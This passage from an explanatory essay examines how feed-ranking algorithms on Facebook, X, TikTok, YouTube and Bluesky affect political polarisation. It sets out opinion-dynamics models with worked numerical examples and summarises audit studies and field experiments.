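These figures give a k(d)/k(0) of 0.92 to 0.95. In the earlier network with 90 per cent of links inside groups, a ratio of 0.92 raises h only from 0.80 to 0.81, and the gap halves in 3.4 rounds instead of 3.1. The earlier soft ranker had a ratio of 0.007 for groups at opposite ends of the scale. In the models, a feed with the measured ratio would hardly differ from an unranked one, even among people who hold on to their initial views.

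The study covers only people who declare their politics, and they may have more partisan friends than most users. It also can't fully separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices, because Facebook's ranker had already learned from what those users clicked.

In a much larger study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues found more segregation. They used aggregated data on 208 million US adults around the 2020 election to compare the political news people could have seen, given their friends, Pages and Groups, with what appeared in their feeds and what they engaged with. The liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less at each stage. There was also a large body of news that almost only conservatives saw, with no equivalent on the liberal side. It included most of the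 news that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

Pages and Groups contributed more to the segregation than friends did. People choose which of these to join, although Facebook also recommends them. The increase in segregation from what people could have seen to what they saw reflects ranking, but also differences in when people logged in and how far they scrolled, so it is an upper bound on what ranking added at that stage.

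Facebook and Twitter may differ in how their users behave as well as in their ranking formulas. Milli and colleagues note that a 2023 experiment found that Facebook's ranking, like Twitter's, increased content from both sides, but with a larger increase for the user's own side.

### Bots on TikTok and YouTube

Researchers can use automated accounts to take users' choices out of the comparison. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 audits with such accounts over 27 weeks of the presidential campaign. They trained each account on Democratic or Republican videos, set its location to one of three states and recorded the videos TikTok recommended, more than 280,000 in all.

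Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the other side, much of it attacking Democrats. A ranker that used only the distance between a video's politics and the viewer's would treat the two sides alike if both supplied similar amounts of content. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for engagement with the videos, so it doesn't seem to arise because Republican videos were more popular. The accounts were bots that didn't write angry replies, so such replies can't explain the opposing videos they received, though they may explain those shown to Democratic users on X.

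In a field experiment described later, X's feed also leaned to one side, showing more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets (Nature Asia, 2026).

A lopsided feed needs two exposure shares in the model, one for each side. Let c_L be the share of the left's attention that goes to the right, and c_R the share of the right's attention that goes to the left. The gap then shrinks by a factor of 1 − c_L − c_R each round, and if the left starts at 0 and the right at 1, both end at

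c_L / (c_L + c_R).

With shares of 12 and 8 per cent, everyone ends at 0.6. With 10 and 10 per cent, everyone ends at 0.5 and takes exactly as long to get there. Under averaging, a partisan tilt therefore affects which side moves further but need not affect whether the sides agree. These shares are illustrative, because the audits measured what TikTok showed to bots, not what influenced people.

Whether YouTube appears to favor content users agree with depends on what researchers compare its recommendations with. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Muhammad Haroon, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos of different political slants. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's slant, especially to right-leaning accounts. It also recommended more videos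 from conspiracy channels and similar sources the longer accounts followed its recommendations, but these videos remained a small share of the total.

This shows that YouTube personalises by political taste, but not that it recommends more one-sided videos than people would choose themselves. Homa Hosseinmardi, Amir Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested the second claim in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. Several bots first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube built the same profile for each. One bot then watched what the user had watched next, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the top suggestion. Any later difference between what the first bot and the others watched came from the user's choices.

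The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the one that copied the user, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations also became moderate within about 30 videos, whatever the earlier history, while the homepage recommendations changed more slowly.

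The two YouTube studies are compatible because the recommender can lean towards a user's side and still lean less than the user does. On average, following its recommendations passively would therefore have made people's viewing more moderate. But experiments with bots that follow a fixed rule can't show what happens when people pick the most partisan video offered, and a recommender that always includes a partisan video makes that choice easier.

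### Why a platform might favour agreement

Most platforms make money from engagement, so whether they favour agreement should depend on whether agreement produces engagement. In two economic models, it does so under different conditions.

*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and James Siderius, 2024) describes users who receive an article and decide whether to share it. The article may contain misinformation, and users find it more believable if it suits their politics. They enjoy the positive reactions that sharing brings but don't want to be called out for spreading falsehoods. Sharing is more attractive if others are likely to pass the article on, so users' decisions reinforce one another. The platform chooses how much users share with their own side and how much with the other to maximize engagement.

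The best choice for the platform depends on how reliable the articles are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing an article brings a user a benefit of 1 and being called out brings a loss of 5. If the article is false, someone will call the user out with probability 0.4 in a mixed audience and 0.1 in a like-minded one. When the article has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the expected loss in a mixed audience is 0.2 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, so the user shares it and the platform can send it to everyone. When the chance is 70 per cent, the expected loss is 1.4 in a mixed audience and 0.35 in a like-minded one, so the user shares the article only among like-minded people.

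Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform showing unreliable articles profits most by creating a filter bubble of like-minded users. It has no such reason to separate the two sides when articles are reliable, so agreement ranking is most profitable when it does the most damage. The platform is more likely to create a filter bubble when society is more polarised and the content is more divisive.

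This reasoning depends on what counts as engagement. In this model, a person who challenges an article discourages others from sharing it, which costs the platform money. On X, people challenge a post by replying to it, and a predicted reply raises the post's score. A platform that profits from arguments has less reason to separate people who disagree.

In *Ranking for Engagement*, Fabrizio Germano, Vicenç Gómez and Francesco Sobbrio examine how much weight a platform's ranking gives to likes, shares and similar responses, and how far it personalises the results. People tend to click on what ranks highly and to like or share what fits their views, so popular items move up and become more popular still. Giving these responses more weight or personalising the results more can increase engagement, but also misinformation and polarisation. The researchers find some support for these predictions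 in the effects of Facebook's 2018 update, which gave more weight to "meaningful social interactions" such as comments and shares.

How a feed weights likes affects whether readers see posts they agree with. Suppose 60 readers are on the left and 40 on the right, and each likes the one post from their own side. A feed that ranks only by likes puts the left-wing post first for everyone, including the right-wing readers who disagree with it. If the feed instead gives less weight to likes from people unlike the reader, right-wing readers see their own side's post first once a left-wing like counts for less than two thirds of a right-wing one. A platform can therefore rank by agreement without any data on the posts' politics, because the likes it weights most come from people who happen to share the reader's views.

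### Feeds that fit the formula

The agreement-ranking formula, with attention k(d) falling as distance grows, best describes a feed that ranks by likes from similar people or by what users say they want to see. It describes Facebook's ranking of news in 2014 and 2015 fairly well, but attention there fell so gently with distance that the ranking would barely delay agreement. The formula has the wrong sign for Twitter in early 2023, when opposing posts got more than their share of attention. The sign is uncertain for X today. The bonus for mutual follows and the shift in weight from replies towards likes should have moved the feed towards agreement since the studies of 2023 and 2024, but nobody has published a comparable measurement under the new weights.

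In a model of a feed that rewards arguments, k(d) would have to rise with distance over at least part of the scale. Motsch and Tadmor's simulations suggested that favouring distant opinions can keep a population from splitting into separate groups, but people in those simulations moved towards the opinions they met. Posts that draw angry replies are probably the least likely to persuade anyone. With such a feed, whether opposing posts move readers' opinions closer or further away matters more than how many of those posts there are.

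Ranking by viewing time may favour agreement for one person and outrage for another, so TikTok's formula doesn't show whether its feed ranks by agreement. The feed's partisan tilt also means that k would have to depend on the reader's side as well as on distance.

Under pure averaging, permanent division requires feeds to remove the other side completely, and none of these studies found that for the average user. In the Twitter study, 16 per cent of political tweets in the ranked feed came from the other side, and in the 2015 Facebook study more than a fifth of the news links shown to liberals were cross-cutting. These figures are averages, so a minority of people may still see no opposing posts at all.

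## Where the network assumptions fail for algorithmic feeds

Two sides that see plenty of each other's posts may still fail to agree, because DeGroot's consensus result also assumes that everyone who influences others can be influenced, and that people see one another's true opinions. Simple versions of the model also give everybody the same kind of feed and track only one issue. Real feeds break all of these assumptions. Breaking some of them makes lasting division more likely, while breaking others makes it less likely.

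### Influence from strangers

Under the DeGroot rule, people are influenced only by others in the network, and agreement requires a chain of attention from each person to every other. A recommended video from a stranger doesn't fit these assumptions, because the stranger will probably never learn what the viewer thinks.

Videos of this kind now take up much of the time people spend on the largest platforms. Americans spent 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time viewing friends' content in January 2025, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta. They spent most of their Instagram time on Reels, short videos that come entirely from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. On TikTok, people spend more than 70 per cent of their time on the For You feed,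 which selects videos by predicted interest.

Some of the other 83 per cent of Facebook time goes to content from public figures and organisations that people follow, rather than from strangers. But the share of time spent on friends' content fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram in the two years before January 2025.

To see what this does to the model, suppose the members of two groups give a share r of their weight to strangers' content and the rest to their contacts, whose homophily is h. Let D be the difference between the average stance of the content one group sees and the average stance of the content the other group sees. If the strangers never change their views and D stays fixed, then

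gap(t+1) = (1 − r) h gap(t) + r D,

and the gap settles at

lasting gap = r D / (1 − (1 − r) h).

With h at 0.8, the lasting gap is 36 per cent of D if r is 10 per cent, and 96 per cent of D if r is 83 per cent. (Viewing time is only a rough guide to r, since a remark from a friend may count for more than an hour of strangers' videos.)

The result doesn't depend on the groups' initial gap. If everyone starts at 0.5 but one group sees content that averages 0.3 and the other 0.7, the groups move apart and stay apart. Two groups with no links between them would never agree under DeGroot updating, but here they come to agree if both see the same content, because D is then zero. When strangers supply most of a feed, the outcome depends less on who follows whom than on whether the recommender shows the two groups different content.

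### Models of users and content

Several models leave out contacts and study only users and the content they see. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes a model by Rossi and colleagues as one of the first. That model, from *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), has one user and two articles, one at each extreme of an issue. The recommender learns from the user's clicks which article to show. Its recommendations make the user's opinion more extreme, so the user clicks more, which reinforces the recommender's choice.

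For example, suppose a user's next opinion gives 10 per cent of the weight to their initial opinion, 70 per cent to their current one and 20 per cent to the article they see. In the long run, the initial opinion counts for a third and the article for two thirds. On a scale from −1 to 1, two users who start at 0.2 and −0.2 and always see articles at 1 and −1 respectively end at about 0.73 and −0.73.

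Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, extend this to a large population and to content with any stance. Their recommender shows a random item at regular intervals and otherwise repeats the past item that got the best response, which is the one closest to the user's opinion at the time. They ask whether a survey of the whole population would reveal what happens to individuals.

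A recommender can change individual users' opinions without changing the overall distribution of opinions. In the simplest case, it picks one random item for each user at the start and always shows them that item. Suppose the items have the same bell-shaped distribution as the users' initial opinions, with standard deviation σ. If users keep no weight on their initial opinions, each one ends up with the opinion in their item. The distribution of opinions is then the same as before, but the typical user has moved by 1.4σ, the typical distance between two people picked at random. With the weights in the previous example, the spread of opinions falls to 0.75σ, so the population looks somewhat more united, while the typical user has moved by 0.94σ.

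A survey could still detect the change by comparing groups. The random items are unrelated to party, so if users put no weight on their initial opinions, both parties end with the same average opinion even though the variance stays the same. Interviewing the same people twice would also reveal the change.

Davidson and Ye add likes, watch time and popularity. Their simulations have 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1, and videos that each take one of a fixed number of evenly spaced stances. Users watch more of a video if it is on their side of the issue, and the more they watch, the more it influences them. The recommender favours what each user has liked and watched before, but also gives some weight to whatever is getting the most likes overall.

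The outcome depended heavily on which stances were available in the content. When the only stances were the two extremes, users watched and liked over 90 per cent of what they saw, and they moved to opposite ends of the scale. When a neutral stance was added, neutral content went viral and drew opinions to the centre. Polarisation generally fell with three to nine stances. With 11 or more, most users could find something close to what they already thought, and opinions changed little.

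With 11 stances, polarisation rose when popularity had less than half the weight in the ranking and fell when popularity had more. This fits the two-group formula, since a viral post reduces D when both groups see it.

Virality may not help as much on a real platform. The users' initial opinions were balanced around 0, and users tended to like content close to their own views, so neutral content had the widest appeal. A feed that rewards angry replies could make quite different posts go viral. The simulations that varied the number of stances also gave popularity exactly half the weight, the point at which the outcome switched in the other simulations, so slightly different settings might have changed those results. The videos are also implausibly persuasive. In the main simulations, a single video at the extreme of 1 moves a user from 0.1 to 0.6. Davidson and Ye found a similar pattern,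 with smaller effects, when they made users much harder to influence.

In all these models, users can't protect their opinions from the recommender. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) gives them a way to. Users in its model have contacts as well as recommended content, which influences them directly only if they click on it. A "reactive" user starts clicking less after noticing that their opinion has moved too far from where it began. A user who initially clicks on 80 per cent of recommendations and halves that rate each time would click on 2.5 per cent after five reductions.

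Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and the contacts' opinions are both far enough from the user's initial opinion, the user's probability of clicking falls to zero. The recommender can still influence the user indirectly, through contacts who keep clicking. Users who want to keep their views can therefore limit how far a feed moves them, but this also preserves any initial division.

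### A few very large accounts

Golub and Jackson assume mutual links when they calculate how long agreement takes, and they only conjecture that the result also holds for one-way links. One-way links need not prevent agreement, but they can greatly change whose opinion everyone ends up with.

Suppose everyone gives 1 per cent of their attention to one account. If the link is mutual and the account's owner listens equally to all these people, the owner's influence on the final opinion is about 1 per cent. But suppose the owner keeps 99 per cent of the weight on their own opinion and gives only 1 per cent to everyone else. The owner's influence is then 50 per cent. In general it is

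a / (a + b),

where a is the share of attention each person gives to the owner and b is the share the owner gives to other people. The size of the population doesn't matter, so a million more followers would not dilute the owner's influence.

This matters for whether crowds get facts right, which requires every member's influence to shrink towards zero as the society grows. Golub and Jackson call such a society "wise". With mutual links and equal attention to all contacts, a society fails to be wise only if one person keeps a fixed fraction of all the links as the network grows. With one-way links, a small group can prevent wisdom just by receiving some minimum share of everybody's attention, even indirectly. In the example, half of the owner's initial error remains in the consensus, whether the population is a thousand or a billion.

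Golub and Jackson also identify two conditions that together guarantee wisdom. Roughly, no group may receive far more attention than it gives (balance), and small groups must give enough attention to the rest of the population (dispersion). Large accounts on social media often fail the first condition. A ranker can make this worse by recommending popular posts to people who don't follow the poster, since the poster then gets some attention from nearly everyone. Viral posts that bring two sides together can therefore lead them to agree on something false. Golub and Jackson show that a fast consensus is no more likely to be right than a slow one.

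Large accounts can also prevent agreement if each side has its own. Suppose the members of each group give 5 per cent of their weight to a commentator on their side who listens to nobody, and h is 0.8 for the rest of their attention. The gap between the groups then settles at 21 per cent of the distance between the two commentators. If both groups split that 5 per cent equally between the two commentators, the gap would close.

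Reaching people first can matter as much as reaching many of them. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies issues on which most people start with no opinion and adopt one when information first reaches them. Each person who starts with information is the first source for those closest to them in the network, and the weight of their information depends on the size of that group. The final opinion may therefore reflect only a fraction of what people knew at the start. If everyone has the same number of links and one post is the first that 60 per cent of people see on a new issue, its author gets about 60 per cent of the influence on the final opinion, even if a hundred other people were equally well informed.

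### When only some feeds are ranked

The same formula for effective homophily applies to everyone only if everyone has the same ranker. But some people choose a chronological feed, and a few can set their own rules. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a tool that lets users of the social network Bluesky see how their feed works and change it.

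A minority with unranked feeds can be enough to keep the two sides in contact. In the usual example, two equal groups start with opinions of 0 and 1, and 90 per cent of links are within groups. If 24 per cent of each group have unranked feeds and the rest see no posts from the other group, the outcome depends on how the ranker removes those posts.

If the ranking filters by group, users with ranked feeds still see everyone in their own group, including those with unranked feeds, who take in opinions from the other group and pass them on. Only 24 per cent of people see the other group, which makes up 10 per cent of what they see, or 2.4 per cent averaged over everyone. Each round multiplies the gap between the groups by 1 − 2 × 0.024, or 0.952. The gap halves in about 14 rounds, and everyone eventually agrees.

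If the ranker instead shows each user the ten posts closest to their own opinion, it cuts off this route. After the first round, the unranked users on the left have moved to 0.1, while the ranked users there are still at 0. A ranked user on the left who follows at least ten others like them therefore sees only posts at 0 and never moves. If users follow 18 accounts on their own side, about 14 of those would belong to ranked users, so most ranked users would follow at least ten. If all of them do, the unranked users settle at 0.12 and 0.88, between the two ranked camps, and cannot influence either.

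| Feeds | Rounds to halve the gap | Gap that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone unranked | 3 | none |
| 24% unranked, the rest filtered by group | 14 | none |
| 24% unranked, the rest shown the ten closest posts | never halves | 94% |
| Everyone filtered by group | never halves | 100% |

The outcome also depends on who opts out of ranking. Suppose the ranker filters by group and all the unranked users are on the left, where they make up 48 per cent of the group. The gap still shrinks to 0.952 of its size each round. But nobody on the right sees the left, so the right keeps its initial opinion and the left moves all the way to it.

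Ranking also affects people whose own feeds are unranked. Suppose everyone keeps 10 per cent of their weight on their initial opinion and the ranker filters by group. The lasting gap between left and right is then 0.73 among users with ranked feeds and 0.60 among those with unranked feeds, compared with 0.36 if nobody had a ranked feed. The gap among the unranked users stays large because, although their own feeds are mixed, most of the people they follow get one-sided ones. A study comparing the two groups of users would find a difference of 0.13, but turning the ranker off for everyone would reduce the overall gap by 0.34, from 0.70 to 0.36.

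### What people post and what they think

A feed shows what people post, which may differ from what they think, and people who never post have no influence through it. The number of such people is probably growing, since the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that people are now much less likely to post publicly on Facebook and Instagram and mostly share things in private messages. These messages may still carry opinions between people whom the ranking keeps apart, but group chats can be as homophilous as other circles of friends.

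If the people who post are more extreme than those who don't, the feed can polarise a population even without ranking. Baumann and colleagues found that more active users in Twitter debates held more extreme opinions. Suppose a tenth of the left posts and holds opinion 0, while the rest are silent at 0.4. On the right, the same share posts at 1 and the rest are silent at 0.6. The two groups' average opinions are then 0.28 apart. If each person adopts the average opinion of the posts they read, and 90 per cent of those posts come from their own side, everyone on the left moves to 0.1 and everyone on the right to 0.9 in the first round. The gap nearly triples to 0.8, then shrinks by a fifth each round, but doesn't fall below its initial size until round 6.

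People may also post something other than what they think. Buechel, Hellmann and Kloessner (2014) study people who average the opinions their contacts express, but who adjust what they say themselves to fit in with those contacts or to stand out from them. The more a person conforms, the less influence that person has on the final opinion. Conformity doesn't necessarily make the group less accurate and can even make it more accurate, presumably because a very well-connected person who conforms loses some excess influence.

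Exaggeration is more likely to divide people. Suppose everyone's posts overstate their opinion's distance from the midpoint by a factor of e. The gap between the two sides' posts is then e times the gap between their opinions, so the gap in opinions is multiplied by e × h each round. If h is 0.8, overstating by 25 per cent keeps the gap constant, and overstating by more widens it. Averaging can then produce opinions more extreme than anyone held before, because posts can be more extreme than anyone's actual opinion.

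Ranking may encourage exaggeration. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from engagement ranking what kinds of messages spread, which gradually changes the supply of posts for everyone. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure this effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it could become. Suppose 10 per cent of posts are hostile, hostile posts reach 20 per cent more readers than others, and people choose each style in proportion to the number of readers it reached in the last round. After 12 rounds, about half of all posts are hostile, even though nobody's opinions have changed.

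By then half the posts in a chronological feed would be hostile too, and about 54 per cent of those in a ranked one, so comparing the two, as Milli and colleagues did, would miss most of the ranker's effect. Clementson makes a similar point about research on persuasion. Ranking may pose serious risks by changing the supply of posts, even if studies disagree about whether it changes individual readers' beliefs in the short term.

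Many posts don't express an opinion that a reader could average. Stepnik and Gray (2026), in *How social media users get their news*, followed Australian social media users over time, including people who said they avoided the news. The avoiders still repeatedly came across major news events in memes, hot takes, call-outs and comment threads. Two readers may draw opposite conclusions from the same ironic meme. If such misreadings are random, they largely cancel out for someone who reads many posts. But if readers tend to see their own view confirmed, the effect resembles biased assimilation.

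### Several issues at once

The consensus result applies equally to several issues if people give each contact the same weight on all of them. Golub and Jackson point out that an opinion in their model can be a list of numbers, one for each issue. Each issue then converges separately, under the same conditions as in the single-issue case.

Disagreements do change, however, as averaging shrinks them. In the earlier population of four equal groups, divided by age and politics, 90 per cent of links stay on the same political side. Suppose the young and the old start 0.6 apart on housing policy, while the left and the right start only 0.1 apart. Each round of averaging cuts the age gap to 0.1 of its size but the political gap only to 0.8. After two rounds, the young and the old are 0.006 apart and the left and the right are 0.064 apart, so the remaining disagreement over housing is mainly political.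 When this happens on many issues, a person's opinion on one comes to predict their opinion on the others. Golub and Jackson credit DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) with this kind of network explanation for why political opinions tend to line up along a single dimension.

A ranker can strengthen or weaken this effect. If it sorts people by political slant, the political division takes even longer to close. If it sorts them by interests such as football or cooking, and those interests have little to do with politics, people on both sides may see more of each other's posts than if they saw only the accounts they follow.

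When a feed ranks posts by agreement, disagreement on one issue can also delay agreement on another, depending on how the ranker combines issues. Suppose two groups are 1 apart on tax and 0.2 apart on local planning, with 90 per cent of links inside groups and the soft ranker from before, k(d) = exp(−5d). If the ranker treats each issue separately, the planning gap halves in about seven rounds and the tax gap in about 150. If it instead uses the straight-line distance between people's positions on both issues, the groups are 1.02 apart, almost entirely because of tax. The ranker then hides most of the other group's posts about planning as well, and both gaps take about 160 rounds to halve.

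The opposite happens if the ranker averages the distances over many issues. Two groups that are 1 apart on tax but agree on nine other issues have an average distance of only 0.1. The ranker then shows them many of each other's posts, and the tax gap halves in about five rounds. So the same feed can speed up agreement between people who disagree on one issue and delay it between people who disagree on every issue. If people who disagree on one issue become more likely to disagree on the others over time, the feed will delay agreement between more pairs of people.

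Recommendations can also lead people from one topic to another. Someone might start with videos about diet and end up with videos about vaccines, which a model with one opinion per person can't describe. Davidson and Ye suggest adding several topics to their model to represent this spillover, including "rabbit holes" in which increasingly extreme recommendations leave a user surrounded by conspiracy content.

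## Field experiments on feeds and beliefs

Experiments with real users can come close to the comparison the models require between feeds with and without a ranker. Researchers pick users at random, change their feeds, leave everyone else's alone and survey both groups afterwards. The main difference from the models is that the experiments change only a few people's feeds, and nearly everyone those people follow keeps the same feed as before.

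### Chronological feeds and fewer like-minded sources

In the autumn of 2020, Meta worked with outside academics to alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part in research on the US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen participants a chronological feed for three months, while the others kept the ranked one. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), the samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

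People with chronological feeds used the platforms less. NYU's CSMaP reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that participants with ranked feeds spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average US user, while those with chronological feeds spent 37 per cent more. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people about half as much uncivil content but over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues still found no significant difference between the groups in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge.

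Averaging models would also have predicted almost no difference on Facebook. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7 per cent of the ranked feed and 48.1 per cent of the chronological one, while cross-cutting sources supplied 20.7 and 18.7 per cent. Both shares were about a tenth lower in the chronological feed, so the balance between the two sides hardly changed. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out from the study's supplement that, for political posts alone, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources. The experiment was therefore a good test of Facebook's ranking as a whole, but it could show little about whether one-sided feeds divide people.

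Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, did reduce the share of posts people saw from like-minded sources. Over the same three months, for about half of the 23,377 participants, they demoted everything posted by friends, Pages and groups that Facebook's classifier placed on the participant's own political side. On a typical day, these participants saw 92 posts from like-minded sources out of 255, compared with 143 out of 267 in the control group.

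| Facebook feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources | Effective homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked as usual | 53.7% | 20.7% | 0.44 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 0.44 |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 0.13 |

The last column leaves out sources with no clear political lean. When posts were demoted, these sources filled more of the freed space than cross-cutting sources did.

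Averaging predicts that people with the third feed would become more moderate, because the average stance in the feed moved towards the centre. The reinforcement model predicts the same, because these people received fewer pushes from their own side. Repulsion predicts that some of them would become more extreme. Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in either direction on eight measures, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and positions on issues. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 towards greater loyalty to the participant's own side, but not statistically significant. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on every measure, and none of their 272 subgroup comparisons was significant.

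Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw, and Facebook is a small part of most people's information. People may react more to an increase in like-minded content, which the researchers chose not to test for ethical reasons, than to a decrease. Participants also partly offset the treatment by engaging more readily with the like-minded posts they still saw.

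### Emergency changes during the experiments

Facebook's ordinary ranking changed while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures around the election, partly to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent starting on 3 November, so the change affected more than half of the three months. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but did not report the measures.

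Some of that difference would probably have remained without the measures. If the measures cut untrustworthy content in ranked feeds by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and did not affect chronological feeds, then without them the ordinary ranker would still have shown about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently.

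Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stood. They had also warned in the original paper that a different ranking algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta said it had been open about the changes. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers hadn't discussed the changes much.

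The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the one about polarisation. Nobody has shown that the emergency measures changed the balance between like-minded and opposing posts. However, Bagchi and colleagues note that other results could be affected if people who see more misinformation also see more partisan news. The Facebook experiments can't show how the ranker would have affected opinions without the emergency measures.

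Another Meta experiment from the same election, published in July 2026, has the same problem. For three months, Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues took posts by sources that had repeatedly shared falsehoods out of the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that exposure to these sources fell by about 70 per cent, but none of ten outcomes changed on either platform, including polarisation and belief in false claims. On Facebook, this removed only about three of 250 posts a day. Even if each removed post had been at the opposite end of the scale from its replacement, the average stance in the feed would have moved by only 0.012, so averaging predicts no visible effect. A false post might still do harm in ways that its stance doesn't capture.

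### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers who build their own platform don't depend on a company's cooperation or on a ranker that may change without notice. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments.

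In three of the experiments, each participant started with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. In the slanted version, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched and one took the other side. In the balanced version, two took each side. After five videos, participants answered questions about policy, the opposing party and the media. The average session lasted 23 minutes, according to Penn CSSLab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The fourth experiment tested "rabbit holes" by showing people fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level of extremity.

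The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect. The choice of first video did affect the views of ideological moderates, which shows that the videos could persuade.

The treatment changed exposure less than one might expect from the three-to-one ratio. Someone who picked recommendations at random would see on average 3.5 videos out of five on the first video's side in the slanted version, and 3 in the balanced version. The difference is small because choosing a video from the other side slants the next recommendations toward that side. Someone who always picked the first video's side would see five such videos in either version, since both always offered at least one. The minimum wage experiment by Guess and Coppock changed exposure far more, by replacing one of only two videos, but its participants couldn't choose what to watch.

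Opinion-averaging models predict a very small change in opinion when exposure differs by half a video. Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small groups of susceptible people. The experiments are evidence against the idea that one session with a slanted recommender radicalises a typical viewer.

### Hostile posts on X and Bluesky

The experiments described so far varied which side people heard from. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in Science in 2025 under a different title), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead varied how hostile the posts were. They recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024 and gave them a browser extension that could rearrange their For You feeds.

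A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. After three days with no changes, the researchers ran two separate experiments for a week, each with its own control group:

- Among 727 people, they moved hostile posts far down the treated participants' feeds, which cut exposure by 91 per cent.
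- Among 529 people, they added hostile posts that fitted the treated participants' own attitudes, which raised exposure by 23 per cent.

Participants then rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated them 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, respectively), but changes of similar size in opposite directions, from two separate experiments, are hard to attribute to chance. Nearly three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension, so few can have been answering to please the researchers.

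Hostile posts from the reader's own side made people colder towards the other party. A model based on the distance between opinions would not have predicted this, because in such a model a post close to the reader's opinion barely moves it. Piccardi and colleagues did not measure opinions on issues, so their results don't show whether those moved as well. The changes in anger and sadness that people reported while scrolling had gone by the final survey. The researchers ran no later survey to check whether the change in warmth lasted.

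In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, 2026), William Brady and colleagues tested a Bluesky feed that gave less weight to posts by politically extreme users. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to use this feed, a chronological feed or one ranked by predicted engagement for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Participants agreed to keep the assigned feed as their default, log in twice a day and post or respond at least three times a week, so they may have been more active than ordinary users.

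The engagement feed amplified emotional, moralising or toxic posts about the two political sides. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the third feed reduced this amplification without making the platform less enjoyable.

The study mainly examined participants' beliefs about other people, such as how much of Bluesky's content was toxic and how much each party disliked the other. The researchers argue that engagement ranking distorts these beliefs and makes the parties seem to dislike each other more than they do. This resembles the earlier case in which everyone's posts overstate their opinions, but a distorted impression of others doesn't by itself show that the reader's own opinion has changed.

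### Switching X's algorithm on and off

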